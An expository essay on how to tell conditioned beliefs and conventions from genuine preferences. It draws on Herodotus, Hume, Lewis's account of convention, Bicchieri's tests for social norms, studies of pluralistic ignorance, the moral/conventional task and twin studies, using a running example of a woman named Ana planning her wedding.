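# Cultural convention and genuine preference: how to tell whether an unexamined belief is conditioned

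## What do "convention", "preference" and "conditioned belief" mean?

People pick up most of their beliefs, and many of their wants, from parents, friends, teachers and the wider culture, and later experience them as their own. Some would hold up if the person examined them, while others have no support except that everyone nearby thinks or wants the same. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have all tried to say how a person might tell the two apart. This takes some care with words, because in everyday talk people use "conditioned", "conventional" and "not really yours" more or less interchangeably.

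The Greek historian Herodotus told an early story about this problem in his *Histories*, written in the fifth century BC (trans. A. D. Godley, 1920). Darius, king of Persia, asked some Greeks at his court how much money they would take to eat the bodies of their dead fathers. They said they would not do it for any sum. He then summoned the Callatiae, an Indian people who did eat their dead parents, and asked, while the Greeks listened through interpreters, what they would take to burn them instead. The Callatiae cried out and told him not to mention such a thing. Baldwin (2026), in *Nomoi and Cannibalism in Herodotus’ Histories*, notes that the Callatiae reacted more strongly than the Greeks, since in the Greek text they order a king to keep a reverent silence. Baldwin also observes that both peoples wanted much the same thing, a respectful end for the dead.

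Herodotus concluded that every nation, offered all the customs in the world, would "after examination" put its own first. He closed with a line from the poet Pindar, "custom is lord of all", although G. C. Macaulay, another translator of Herodotus, held that Pindar meant the natural law by which the strong prevail over the weak. Scholars also disagree about how far Herodotus's lesson goes. Kingsley (2024), in *Tolerance or Relativism?*, argues that Herodotus went beyond tolerance and treated each people's customs as valid for that people, partly because Darius follows neither custom and watches both from outside. The story alone supports a weaker conclusion, that when two groups feel equally certain of opposite things, their certainty cannot settle the matter. It doesn't show that both are right, or that neither had a reason.

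"After examination" is disturbing because it means Herodotus expected people to favour their own customs even after looking at others, presumably because they judge foreign customs by standards they learned along with their own. Darius's method was also cruder than it seems, since he varied only the payment. He never asked the Greeks whether they would go on burning their dead if other Greeks gave it up, or how they would justify burning to somebody who had never seen it done. A refusal at any price shows how firmly a person holds to a custom, but it doesn't show why.

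### Beliefs and wants

Each refusal at Darius's court involved both a want (not to do this to one's father) and a belief (that doing it would be an outrage), which can go wrong in different ways. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) retells an example from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows, writing down what goes into it. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper changes the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective changes the list. Wants are like the shopper's list and beliefs are like the detective's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes beliefs as true or false according to how the world is, and desires as only satisfied or unsatisfied.

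The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire reports little sign of a consensus on what the image literally means. Some philosophers, thinking of moral convictions, have proposed hybrid states called "besires" that would behave like both lists at once. The Greeks' horror at eating the dead might well be such a conviction. The rough contrast is enough for most everyday cases.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff define a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular person ranks one thing above another. This differs from a claim that the first thing *is* better, which somebody else could dispute.

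The classic answer to whether a preference can be mistaken comes from Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He argued that a passion is not a copy of anything, so it cannot be a bad copy. Being angry no more refers to some other object than being over five feet tall does. Hume allowed two exceptions, both due to a faulty judgment that accompanies the passion. A person may fear or hope for something that does not exist, or may choose means that will not achieve the end. His example is a fruit that he wants because he thinks it delicious: "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff give a modern equivalent, a person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing it, she will probably lose the preference too.

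Some critics of Hume's limit hold that preferences are a kind of belief and so are open to the same criticism. Others hold that a person's wants can be at fault by her own standards, as when a smoker would rather not want to smoke. But even on Hume's narrow view, many wants can be corrected because they rest on beliefs about what the thing wanted is like or will lead to.

So "is it conditioned?" means different things for a belief and a want. For a belief, it asks whether the person would go on holding it whether or not there was any reason to believe it. Beliefs can be judged by a standard outside the person, which is whether they are true and how good the evidence is. Wants have no such standard, at least not directly, so the question is whether the person would still want the thing if nobody were pressing her to and she knew the relevant facts.

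### Learned from others, or conditioned?

A belief can come from a person's parents or culture without being conditioned. If only the beliefs she worked out for herself counted as unconditioned, almost none would. Jonathan Adler, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, quotes C. A. J. Coady on how much people take on trust: many have never seen a baby born, and most have never examined the circulation of the blood or made the observations behind the claim that stars are immensely distant. Adults teach children that seven eights are fifty-six by having them chant it, as they themselves learned it, and it would be silly to call that belief a prejudice.

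The shortcut leaves out Adler's distinction between the source a belief started from and the source that sustains it now. In his example, Mary tells him that Joan is in Arkansas, and he believes it on her word. Then he gets a postcard from Joan, sent from Arkansas. The belief still began with Mary, but it hardly depends on her any more. Multiplication is similar, since a child who doubts the chant can lay out seven rows of eight counters and count them.

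A *socially acquired belief* is one that a person learned from other people, whether or not it is well supported. A *conditioned belief* is a socially acquired belief that the person would keep whether or not there were good reasons for it.

Most beliefs that people acquire from others are never independently confirmed, and philosophers disagree about what entitles a person to hold them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's later entry on testimony, reductionists require positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and these reasons must not themselves rest on more testimony. Their opponents say that a hearer may believe what she is told unless something counts against it. Reductionists have trouble explaining how a three-year-old could be justified in believing her parents, since she has not been around long enough to check their record. The opposing view seems to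 entitle a reader to believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, provided she knows nothing against him. But the distinction requires only that a person can be justified in believing something she learned entirely from others, and both camps accept this.

An *unexamined belief*, by contrast, is one whose reasons the holder has never checked. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief explains, a person can believe something without reflecting on it, and most beliefs are as ordinary as "there is a coffee mug on the desk". Nobody could check them all. An unexamined belief may be well founded, or it may be one the holder would drop after a minute's thought, and she may not know which until she examines it.

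"Conditioned" is a loose word for all this, and it doesn't mean what it means in Ivan Pavlov's work, where dogs came to salivate at a signal that had regularly come before food. Some theories of desire come closer to Pavlov's sense. One proposal in the entry on desire is that a baby first wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, then comes to want her mother's presence for its own sake because it regularly comes before both. If so, simple association produced the want. Hardly anyone would conclude that the child doesn't really want her mother, so origins are a poor guide for wants as well as for beliefs.

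### Conventions and preferences

The words for shared behaviour also need to be distinguished. A *convention* is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it too (the next section gives the formal definition). The standard example is driving on the left in Britain, which drivers do because they want to be on the same side as everyone else, not because they like the left. A *custom*, in the narrow sense, is a shared pattern that each person would follow whatever the others did, such as carrying an umbrella in a rainy town. A *social norm* is a rule that people follow if they believe that others follow it and think it ought to be followed, such as bringing a present to a wedding. Herodotus's word *nomos* covers all of these as well as written law, so "custom" in translations of his work is much broader than the narrow sense used here.

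Conventions and norms rest on *conditional preferences*, such as the driver's, which depend on what a person expects others to do or approve of. Decision theorists use the phrase more widely, for any ranking a person would have if they accepted some proposition. In Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model, which Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff describe, U(X) measures how desirable it would be for X to be true. It is the average value of all the ways the world might be if X held, weighted by how likely each is. Once the person accepts a proposition A, the desirability of X becomes U(A∩X), the value of A and X holding together. Here, A could be a proposition about other people, such as "my friends all expect this of me". If the person ranks X above Y when A is true but Y above X when A is false, their preference depends on other people.

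Such a test cannot detect whether other people shaped a person's underlying values. Jeffrey's model holds fixed the value she puts on each complete way the world might be, and lets only her information change. If those values came from her upbringing, she could rank X first whatever her friends expected and still have got the ranking from other people.

A *genuine preference* is harder to define. As a starting point, it is a want that a person would keep without social pressure and after informed reflection. Richard Arneson has a similar idea of "ideally considered preferences", which are those a person would have after thorough deliberation, in a calm mood, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff remark that there seems to be no easy way to find out what those would be. In a classic 1971 experiment, recounted in the entry on desire, Sarah Lichtenstein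 and Paul Slovic offered people two bets of nearly equal expected value, around $4. People who chose one bet were often willing to pay more for the other when they had to bid. If the way of asking can reverse a preference, there may sometimes be more than one answer to what a person would want on reflection. Philosophers have more detailed accounts of what makes a want a person's own, but they disagree about nearly all of it.

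### Three questions

Someone who says "you only think that because of how you grew up" is usually treating three questions as one: where the attitude came from, whether it depends on what other people now do and expect, and whether the person who holds it would keep it after examining the reasons for it.

Suppose Ana wants a large wedding and believes that people who never marry end up unhappy. She has examined neither the desire nor the belief, and she acquired both from the people around her. She grew up going to her cousins' weddings, with two hundred guests and dancing until morning, and hearing her aunts say "poor man" about the bachelor next door. We can't conclude anything about either attitude from its social origin alone.

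Following a convention and having a preference of one's own may differ in how much they depend on what other people do and expect. Suppose that Ana's friends begin to marry at the registry office with two witnesses, and that her parents tell her they would be just as happy with a lunch. If her wish for a large wedding then fades, it was a conditional preference, and she mostly wanted to do what was expected. If she still wants everyone she loves in one room, the wish came from her family but no longer depends on them.

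The belief is harder to classify. Suppose Ana moves to a city where nobody talks like her aunts and several of her colleagues have never married, and after a year she notices that she no longer holds the belief. She may have dropped it because nobody around her was repeating it, or because her unmarried colleagues seemed content, which is evidence, though from a small sample. The two look the same from the outside. A belief that depends on other people isn't necessarily faulty, since what they do and say is sometimes good evidence of what is true.

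Ana's belief that people who never marry end up unhappy is about a matter of fact, if a messy one. To test it, she would need to compare them with otherwise similar people who did marry, and find out whether marriage made the difference or happier people were more likely to marry. Her aunts could turn out to be right. There is much less to refute in her wish for a large wedding. If she wants one because she thinks a small wedding would hurt her grandmother, she can ask her grandmother. If she learns she was wrong, the wish may disappear, as Hume's desire for a fruit does when he learns he was mistaken about its taste. If she simply loves a crowded dance floor, her wish doesn't rest on a factual belief that could be mistaken.

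Conditioned beliefs can survive examination, just as well-founded ones do. Herodotus expected nations to prefer their own customs even after examining everyone else's. To tell the two kinds of belief apart, we need to know what Ana would have done if the evidence had pointed against her belief. If she would have found a reason to dismiss that evidence, her belief is conditioned, even if it is true.

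If the evidence went against her and she gave the belief up, it was socially acquired and unexamined but never conditioned. She might then be less keen to marry at all, since she had wanted to marry partly to avoid ending up like the man next door, but losing the belief would give her no reason to want fewer guests.

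## How can one tell whether people follow a convention or act on their own preference?

When Ana books a hall for two hundred guests, the booking does not show whether she wants the crowd or wants to avoid a scene with her aunts. Most methods for separating the two motives involve finding out what a person would do if other people behaved or judged differently.

### Lewis on convention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) points out that everyone eats, sleeps and breathes, but these are not conventions. A convention also doesn't require an agreement. In Hume's example, two men rowing a boat fall into a common rhythm without promising each other anything. The American philosopher David Lewis turned Hume's idea into an exact definition in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls his account arguably still the received view in philosophy.

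Lewis started from situations in which each person's best action depends on what the others do. In one of his examples, a telephone call between two people, A and B, cuts off. Both want to reconnect, but they can only do so if one calls back while the other waits. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B rings back | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A rings back** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
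| **A waits** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A combination of actions is an *equilibrium* if neither person could do better by changing only their own action. This game has two equilibria, one with A ringing and one with B ringing, and the payoffs give no reason to favour either. A rule such as "whoever made the call rings back" settles who rings, but only because each person expects the other to follow it.

Lewis's definition, which Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, quotes in full, concerns a group whose members keep meeting the same kind of situation, and a regularity R in what they do there. R is a convention if, in almost any instance of the situation:

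1. nearly all the members follow R;
2. nearly all of them expect the rest to follow it;
3. their preferences about the possible combinations of actions are much alike;
4. as long as nearly everyone follows R, nearly everyone wants each remaining person to follow it as well;
5. there is an alternative regularity R′, which people could not follow at the same time as R, and if nearly everyone followed R′ instead, nearly everyone would want each remaining person to follow that.

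All this must also be common knowledge in the group, which means roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

The clause about R′ makes conventions arbitrary. Callers would have done equally well with a rule that the person who *received* the call rings back. The clause about wanting others to conform excludes plain imitation. A girl who copies an actress's clothes has expectations about the actress, who has none about her and probably doesn't care what she wears.

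On 3 September 1967, Swedish drivers switched from the left side of the road to the right on government orders. The change went smoothly, presumably because the drivers' preference for the left was conditional and reversed once they expected everyone else to drive on the right.

People who follow a convention may still prefer one alternative to another. Bicchieri describes two friends who want to spend time together, but one prefers opera and the other prefers golf. The opera lover gets a payoff of 2 if they go to the opera together, 1 if they play golf together, and 0 if they go separately. If he expects his friend to play golf, he plays golf too. Someone who saw him on the course every week might wrongly conclude that he preferred golf.

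Lewis gives a similar example that is closer to Ana's case. Guests at a party don't much mind what they wear, but each would be embarrassed to dress differently from everyone else, so they wear tuxedos if they expect tuxedos and clown suits if they expect clown suits. Ana's wedding differs in that having a small one wouldn't interfere with anyone else's plans, as driving on the wrong side of the road would. The only thing she might lose is her relatives' good opinion, and Lewis's definition doesn't mention approval.

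### What others do and what others approve of

Bicchieri (2016), in *Diagnosing Norms*, also considers other people's approval. She uses "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, which need not match what a person likes. Someone who loves chocolate but is allergic to it prefers vanilla in this sense. A mother who dislikes hitting her child may likewise "prefer" to do it because the other parents hit theirs and would look down on her if she didn't. Her preference is conditional on what those parents do and approve of. It would be *unconditional* if she were convinced that hitting has merit and would do it in any neighbourhood.

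Two kinds of expectation can matter here: an *empirical expectation* is a belief about what other people do, and a *normative expectation* is a belief about what other people think one ought to do. Both concern only the *reference network*, Bicchieri's term for the people whose conduct and opinions matter to the person choosing. These people may live far away. Bicchieri mentions a Pakistani man who killed his daughter in Milan, where he had lived for twenty years. He was concerned with the honour code of relatives and friends in his old village, not with his Italian neighbours. If Ana moves to a new city and still wants the large wedding, that does little to show the preference is her own as long as she cares what her aunts think.

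Bicchieri defines a custom by unconditional preferences. People follow what she calls a *descriptive norm* if they expect others to follow it, and conventions are a stable kind of descriptive norm. A social norm requires both expectations. Her definitions therefore predict what a typical follower would do as the two expectations vary separately:

| Would a follower still do it if she expected that... | others do it and think one ought to | others do it but don't think one ought to | others think one ought to but don't do it | others neither do it nor think one ought to |
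|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom (umbrellas in the rain) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Convention (side of the road) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Social norm (returning favours) | yes | no | no | no |

The last column gives the basic test, which is whether the person would still do it if she expected others neither to do it nor to approve of it. If she would, her preference is unconditional; otherwise it depends on what she expects of other people, and the middle columns show which expectations matter. Real cases are less clear, since one person may have several motives and people differ in how many others must conform before they will.

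People can all do something, and expect others to do it, without following a convention. Everyone in Philadelphia wears a coat in winter and expects others to, but the cold explains both. When Bicchieri taught at Carnegie Mellon University, many computer science students wore T-shirts and flip-flops in the snow. Seeing them must have changed other people's expectations a little, but the rest of the campus kept wearing coats.

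Excuses are another clue. If someone who has taken more than a fair share says "others are unfair too" or "nobody expected me to be fair this time", Bicchieri infers that their fairness was conditional. Someone committed to fairness for its own sake would need a different kind of excuse. It is useful to notice such excuses in oneself, though people also use whatever excuse comes to mind first.

### Ana's choice in numbers

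Let a large wedding be worth 1 to Ana. A small one is worth 3, minus 4 times the share *p* of her relatives whom she expects to disapprove of it. She chooses the large wedding if

1 > 3 − 4*p*, that is, if *p* > 0.5.

If she expects 80% of her relatives to disapprove, the small wedding is worth 3 − 3.2 = −0.2, so she books the hall. If she expects only 10% to disapprove, it is worth 2.6, and she goes to the registry office. Her preference for the large wedding is conditional because it depends on her expecting most of her relatives to disapprove of a small one.

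If the large wedding is instead worth 5 to Ana and everything else stays the same, she chooses it at any *p*, because the small one is never worth more than 3, even if nobody disapproves. At *p* = 0.8 she makes the same booking as the Ana in the previous case, and only a change in *p* would show the difference between them.

The second Ana still cares what her relatives think, and their disapproval would spoil a small wedding for her, but it doesn't decide which wedding she chooses. The formula also leaves out whether she expects her relatives to have large weddings themselves, and a full version of the test would change that expectation as well.

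The first Ana can have a conditional preference without being a coward. Bicchieri gives three reasons why people meet others' expectations: they fear a penalty, they want to please, or they think the expectations are reasonable. If Ana gives up a quiet wedding out of love for her grandmother, her choice depends on her grandmother's wishes, but most acts of kindness depend on what someone else wants. Conditional preferences can also be a sensible use of information, as when people read other buyers' comments before choosing a refrigerator and copy those who have already tried one.

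### How researchers run the test

The easiest method is to ask. Bicchieri imagines asking a man who tells the truth more or less automatically whether he would continue if he found that people systematically lied. He may answer that it would be stupid to, and he may not have realized until then that his honesty depended on other people's. But he is only predicting, in comfort, what he would do in a world he has never lived in.

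People also answer surveys about sensitive practices with what they think is respectable. Using child marriage as an example, Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, propose asking a father separately when his own daughters married, how many women out of 100 in his community he thinks married before eighteen, whether he thinks it is good for girls to marry that young, and how many men out of 100 he thinks would say it is good. Many existing surveys ask about the father's own opinion and conduct but not his beliefs about others, so their results can't show whether he is acting from conviction or conformity.

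Tossing a coin can make it safer for people to answer honestly. Each respondent tosses one in secret, says "yes" if it lands tails, and answers truthfully if it lands heads. A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal what any one respondent thinks. If 30 people in 100 say "no", about 60% of the group presumably holds that view, because only about half of them were supposed to answer truthfully.

To measure people's beliefs about others, researchers can ask each person to guess how the others answered and pay for guesses that come close. This gives people a reason to think harder, and to resist making their community look good or assuming that everyone agrees with them. Bicchieri and colleagues note that some researchers have found little difference between paid and unpaid guesses.

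Paying people according to their choices can also reveal motives they might not admit in a survey. Bicchieri and colleagues describe an experiment by Bicchieri and Alex Chavez in which one player proposed how to split $10 with another, who could accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. The proposer could offer an equal split, keep $8, or toss a coin to choose between those two. Forty-four per cent of proposers chose the equal split, 44% chose the coin, and 12% kept $8. The coin looks fair but gives the proposer $6.50 on average, so people who simply wanted equal shares had no reason to choose it.

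In a *vignette*, the researcher tells a short story about an invented person and varies what that person's neighbours do and think. Respondents say what the person would do. One version of Ana's story might put the wedding in a town where most couples now marry with two witnesses and nobody minds, and another in a town where people gossip about small weddings for years. A respondent can discuss someone else's fear of gossip without admitting to her own, but her answer may describe people in general rather than herself.

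An experiment can also change people's expectations. In a dictator game, one player decides alone how to divide some money with a stranger. In *Do the Right Thing*, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao (2009) told dictators what people in earlier sessions had done, or what those people had said one ought to do, and varied whether this favoured fairness or selfishness. When dictators received both kinds of information and the two conflicted, their choices followed what they expected others to do. What they expected others to think right made no significant difference once Bicchieri and Xiao controlled for the first expectation.

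Dictators with a fixed taste for fairness would have ignored all these messages, so at least some of the generosity in such games is conditional. But the result is weaker evidence that approval hardly matters in ordinary life, because the dictators were dealing with strangers whose opinion couldn't hurt them, whereas Ana will see her aunts every Christmas.

Bicchieri also proposes a way to tell a kind person from one who follows a norm of cooperation. People who cooperate when they expect their partner to cooperate would face a different choice, in which they must either cooperate while the partner cheats or cheat while the partner cooperates. If the loss is small, a kind person should prefer to be the one who loses, but someone who cooperated only because that was the norm has no reason to.

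### When people misjudge each other

Ana's choice depends on the share of relatives she *expects* to disapprove. If only 20% of them would mind but she believes that 80% would, she will book the hall to satisfy relatives who mostly don't care. When most members of a group make this kind of mistake, privately rejecting a norm but thinking that most others accept it, psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance*.

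People easily mistake convention for preference because they can see what others do but not why. A student who drinks at a party to fit in knows her own reason, but she sees thirty others drinking and assumes they enjoy it, while they assume the same about her. According to *Diagnosing Norms*, people tend to attribute other people's behaviour to private wishes and their own to circumstances. The mistake goes uncorrected as long as fear of ridicule or worse keeps everyone from saying what they think.

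In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found this pattern among Princeton students. Their first study asked 132 undergraduates to rate, on an eleven-point scale, how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. The students rated their own comfort at about 5.3 on average and the average student's at about 7.0. They can't all have been less comfortable than average. However, some may have understated their comfort to look responsible to a researcher, which would produce the same gap, so the comparison is most convincing where the stakes are real.

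In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where husbands typically had the final say over whether their wives took a job. About 87% of the men privately agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man also guessed how many of the others in his session agreed, with a reward for accuracy, and roughly three quarters guessed too low.

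The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. Afterwards, every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. About 32% of the informed men chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The difference in how many had such a job was small and not statistically significant.

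This is close to an ideal version of Bicchieri's test, because chance decided which men learned what the others really thought, and helping meant giving up a gift card. Some men's decision not to help had clearly depended on what they thought other men would say. But about two thirds of the informed men still took the gift card. They may have had other reasons, such as a wife who didn't want a job, and a man can agree that women should be *allowed* to work without wanting to help his own wife find a job.

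### Hiding one's view and misjudging other people's

The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), describes a related phenomenon he calls *preference falsification*, which is publicly expressing a want one doesn't have because of social pressure. Ana does this if she tells her aunts that she has always dreamed of a big wedding.

Preference falsification is misrepresenting one's own preferences, while pluralistic ignorance is a mistake about other people's. Either can happen without the other. A dictator's subjects may all falsify their preferences by applauding his speeches, yet know that everyone else is pretending too. In a study from the early 1970s that Bicchieri recounts in *The Rules We Live By*, every landlord interviewed in Oregon said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. If they were answering honestly,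 they misjudged one another without hiding their own preferences.

False beliefs about what others think and fear of a penalty for dissent often go together, since people who hide their views make it harder for others to guess what anyone thinks. Publishing an honest survey may be enough to correct people's false beliefs about their neighbours, but it does much less for people who already know what their neighbours think and still fear a penalty.

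Figures on female genital cutting show how hard it can be to tell whether people follow a convention or act on their own preference. In Burkina Faso in 2006, according to *Diagnosing Norms*, 72.5% of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone it, but only 11.1% supported the practice. In Sudan the figures were 89.3% and 23.7%. Bicchieri suggests that women may each have thought they were alone in disliking it, or known that others disliked it but had no choice, or never considered an alternative to such a universal practice. The survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations because women were asked about their own attitudes but not their beliefs about other women. Families also generally have this done to girls, so the figures compare a decision by the older generation with the opinions of the younger one.

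### Personal choice and perceived norm in five countries

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) surveyed 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each read seven short scenarios, from a pool of 63, in which a personal wish clashed with local custom. In one, a guest in Brazil would rather refuse a coffee late in the day, though accepting it is part of being a good guest. Participants said what they would do themselves and what they thought most people in the situation would consider appropriate.

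The table gives the share of answers that favoured the personal wish over the custom.

| Participants from | What I would do | What people would think appropriate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 |

In their main text, Borah and colleagues single out Brazil and India for their large positive gaps, but in a caption they name Brazil and South Africa as showing the largest contrast. The appendix figures, from which the table comes, fit both descriptions because South Africa's gap is larger than India's but negative. The totals are harder to reconcile. The researchers report 4,098 valid judgments, but 200 people answering two questions about each of seven scenarios would produce only 2,800. Their account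 of how they filtered the data doesn't explain the surplus, so small differences between countries deserve some caution.

American and South African participants chose the customary action for themselves more often than they thought others required it. These negative gaps suggest that people who follow a norm don't always do so against their own preference. Some of them may simply want to be polite. The pattern also doesn't fit the usual contrast between individualist and collectivist countries, since the United States scores far higher than Brazil on individualism.

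Participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. On average, 80–81% gave the more common answer to these, compared with 89–91% for scenarios set in a nearby country and 88–89% for those in a distant one. Borah and colleagues suggest that familiarity makes norms feel more negotiable. In the coffee scenario, only 20% of Brazilian participants would have accepted the cup, although 80% thought that accepting it was the appropriate thing to do.

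However, the instructions described one of the two options as following the local expectation, so someone who knew nothing about the country had an easy answer. Some of the groups also look tiny, and in small groups the more common answer can have a large share by chance. Even so, insiders plausibly know about exceptions that outsiders don't. If so, a custom that looks unanimous from abroad may be a poor guide to what its followers want.

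The study can't show whether anyone's choice *depended* on the norm. Someone who always accepts coffee because she loves it and someone who accepts it only for fear of offending would give the same two answers. To tell them apart, the researchers would have had to change what participants expected of others, as Bursztyn and his colleagues did in Riyadh.

### Would it be wrong if the authorities allowed it?

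Developmental psychologists use a different test for judgments of right and wrong. Elliot Turiel, in *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), and his colleagues told children about someone breaking a rule and asked whether the act would still be wrong if a teacher or another authority allowed it. Even quite young children tend to say that hitting another child would still be wrong, but that calling a teacher by her first name would be fine if the school permitted it. The researchers also ask how serious the breach is, whether it would be wrong in another country, and why. Turiel concluded that people treat rules about harm, justice and rights as *moral*, meaning that the rules apply whatever an authority says, and other rules as *conventional*.

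This *moral/conventional task* examines people's judgments, whereas Bicchieri's test examines their conduct, and the two can differ. In *Diagnosing Norms*, she allows that somebody might stop returning favours once nobody else returned them, while still believing that people ought to, so that her behaviour would be conditional even though her moral opinion wasn't. Turiel also uses the word "conventional" more broadly than Lewis does, to include rules that need not solve any coordination problem, such as a school's rule about names.

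Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, objected that researchers had mostly used simple playground cases of harm. They gave adults harsher cases, such as rough treatment in military training and the whipping of a sailor. Many more participants accepted the whipping if it took place three hundred years ago, when it was common, than if it took place in the present. Their judgments of the military training also depended on whether the people in command had approved the rough treatment. So some judgments about serious harm varied with time and authority, as only judgments about conventions were supposed to.

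In reply, Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza (2009), in *The Morality of Harm*, repeated part of the study and asked participants to explain their answers. People largely did treat an act as wrong regardless of authority when they saw it as both harmful and unjust, or as a violation of someone's rights. An order can change how people understand an act. For example, a trainee who has volunteered for a brutal exercise that may save his life later is in a different position from the victim of a sadistic sergeant. This reply preserves much of Turiel's distinction, but harm alone no longer makes a rule moral, and people's ideas of what is unjust may themselves come from their culture.

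Disgust can make people treat a rule of etiquette like a moral one. Shaun Nichols (2002), in *Norms with Feeling*, asked about a dinner guest who spits into his glass of water before drinking from it. People tended to judge this wrong even if the host had said it was all right, although spitting in one's own glass hurts nobody and violates no rights.

Turiel's question helps us find out how a person *treats* a rule. If Ana says a small wedding would be fine as long as her family didn't mind, she doesn't think of large weddings as a moral duty. But if she firmly says "it would still be wrong", her answer doesn't show where the conviction came from or whether it is correct. Darius, the highest authority either people had to deal with, permitted both to break their funeral customs and offered to pay them for it, but both refused. By this test, each people would count as holding a moral conviction,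 even though the two convictions were opposed.

### Norms that people have made their own

Bicchieri's test also fails to detect conditioning when people have *internalised* a norm. In *Diagnosing Norms*, she describes such people as having developed moral beliefs that match their society's standards. These beliefs motivate them regardless of what others do, and they feel guilty if they go against them. In a community that practises genital cutting, some people would give it up if they thought everyone else had. Others associate it so strongly with purity and honour that they would continue alone. The second group passes the test for an unconditional preference, even though they came to the practice through their community.

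People's own preferences can quickly begin to shift towards a supposed convention. In another study, Prentice and Miller found that male students' attitudes to drinking moved over a single term towards what they wrongly believed to be the norm, while women's did not. A man who drank reluctantly at the start of term might like drinking by the end of it, and would then continue even if he learned that the other students had never been very keen. The test would classify his drinking as convention at the start of term and as preference at the end, although a mistaken belief about other people had caused the change.

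The test can detect whether a preference depends on other people now, but not whether other people produced it. If a large wedding is worth 5 to Ana, she will choose it whatever her relatives think. That value might come from a love of dancing or from twenty years of hearing her aunts pity the bachelor next door, and she would choose the same wedding either way. Whether an internalised want is really a person's own is a separate question, on which philosophers disagree.

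## How much do upbringing and surroundings shape what people believe and want?

To find out whether Ana wants a large wedding because of her family, we would have to raise her again in a different family and see what she wanted at thirty. Researchers can't do that, so they look for cases where something similar happened without their involvement, such as an adoption or the division of a country.

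Children share their parents' views strikingly often, but this resemblance alone is a poor measure of how much upbringing shapes belief. In a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, 82% of Protestant parents in the United States had teenagers who also called themselves Protestant. The figure was 81% for Catholic parents and 86% for parents with no religion. Teenagers shared their parents' party loyalties at similarly high rates, although in another Pew survey only 16% of parents said it was extremely or very important that their children share their politics.

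But most of these teenagers still lived with the people they agreed with, and parents also pass on genes. Genes don't make someone Catholic rather than Lutheran, but an inherited temperament could partly affect how devout a person is or how much she values order.

### Genes, the shared home and the rest

Twin studies try to separate the influence of genes from that of upbringing. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up together, so if identical twins have more similar attitudes than fraternal twins do, the extra similarity presumably comes from their genes.

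Researchers start from the *variance* of an attitude, a measure of how much people in a group differ on it. The simplest model divides the variance into A (genes), C (whatever makes children who grow up together alike, such as the home) and E (experiences that only one twin had, plus errors of measurement). These shares add up to 1. If r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins, then

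r₁ = A + C and r₂ = ½A + C,

which gives A = 2(r₁ − r₂), C = 2r₂ − r₁ and E = 1 − r₁.

Right-wing authoritarianism is psychologists' term for a preference for obedience, established convention and collective security. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites an earlier German study in which identical twins' scores on it correlated at 0.88 and fraternal twins' at 0.60, after correction for measurement error. The formulas therefore assign 56% of the variance to genes, 32% to the shared home and 12% to the rest.

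These shares depend on assumptions that may be wrong. One is that couples pair up at random, but the twins' parents in that study correlated at 0.45. If people marry partners with similar attitudes, the partners probably share more of the relevant genes, and so do their fraternal twins. If the fraternal twins shared 60% of those genes instead of 50%, A would be 0.28 ÷ 0.4, or 70%, and the share for the home would fall to 18%.

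The formula also relies on the assumption that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than those of fraternal twins, which could bias the result in the opposite direction. If identical twins share more friends, or if strangers react to them in the same way, the formula counts some of the effect of their surroundings as genetic. Critics have long objected to estimates that rely on twins alone, so Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues added parents and ordinary siblings to the comparison in *Not by Twins Alone*.

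Kandler and colleagues did the same with 1,440 German twin families and found that parents influenced their children's authoritarianism through both the home and genes. A further 17% of the variance, after correction for measurement error, came from the two occurring together. Parents who value obedience may pass on genes that incline a child towards it and also run a strict household. Calling that part of the resemblance either inherited or absorbed would be arbitrary.

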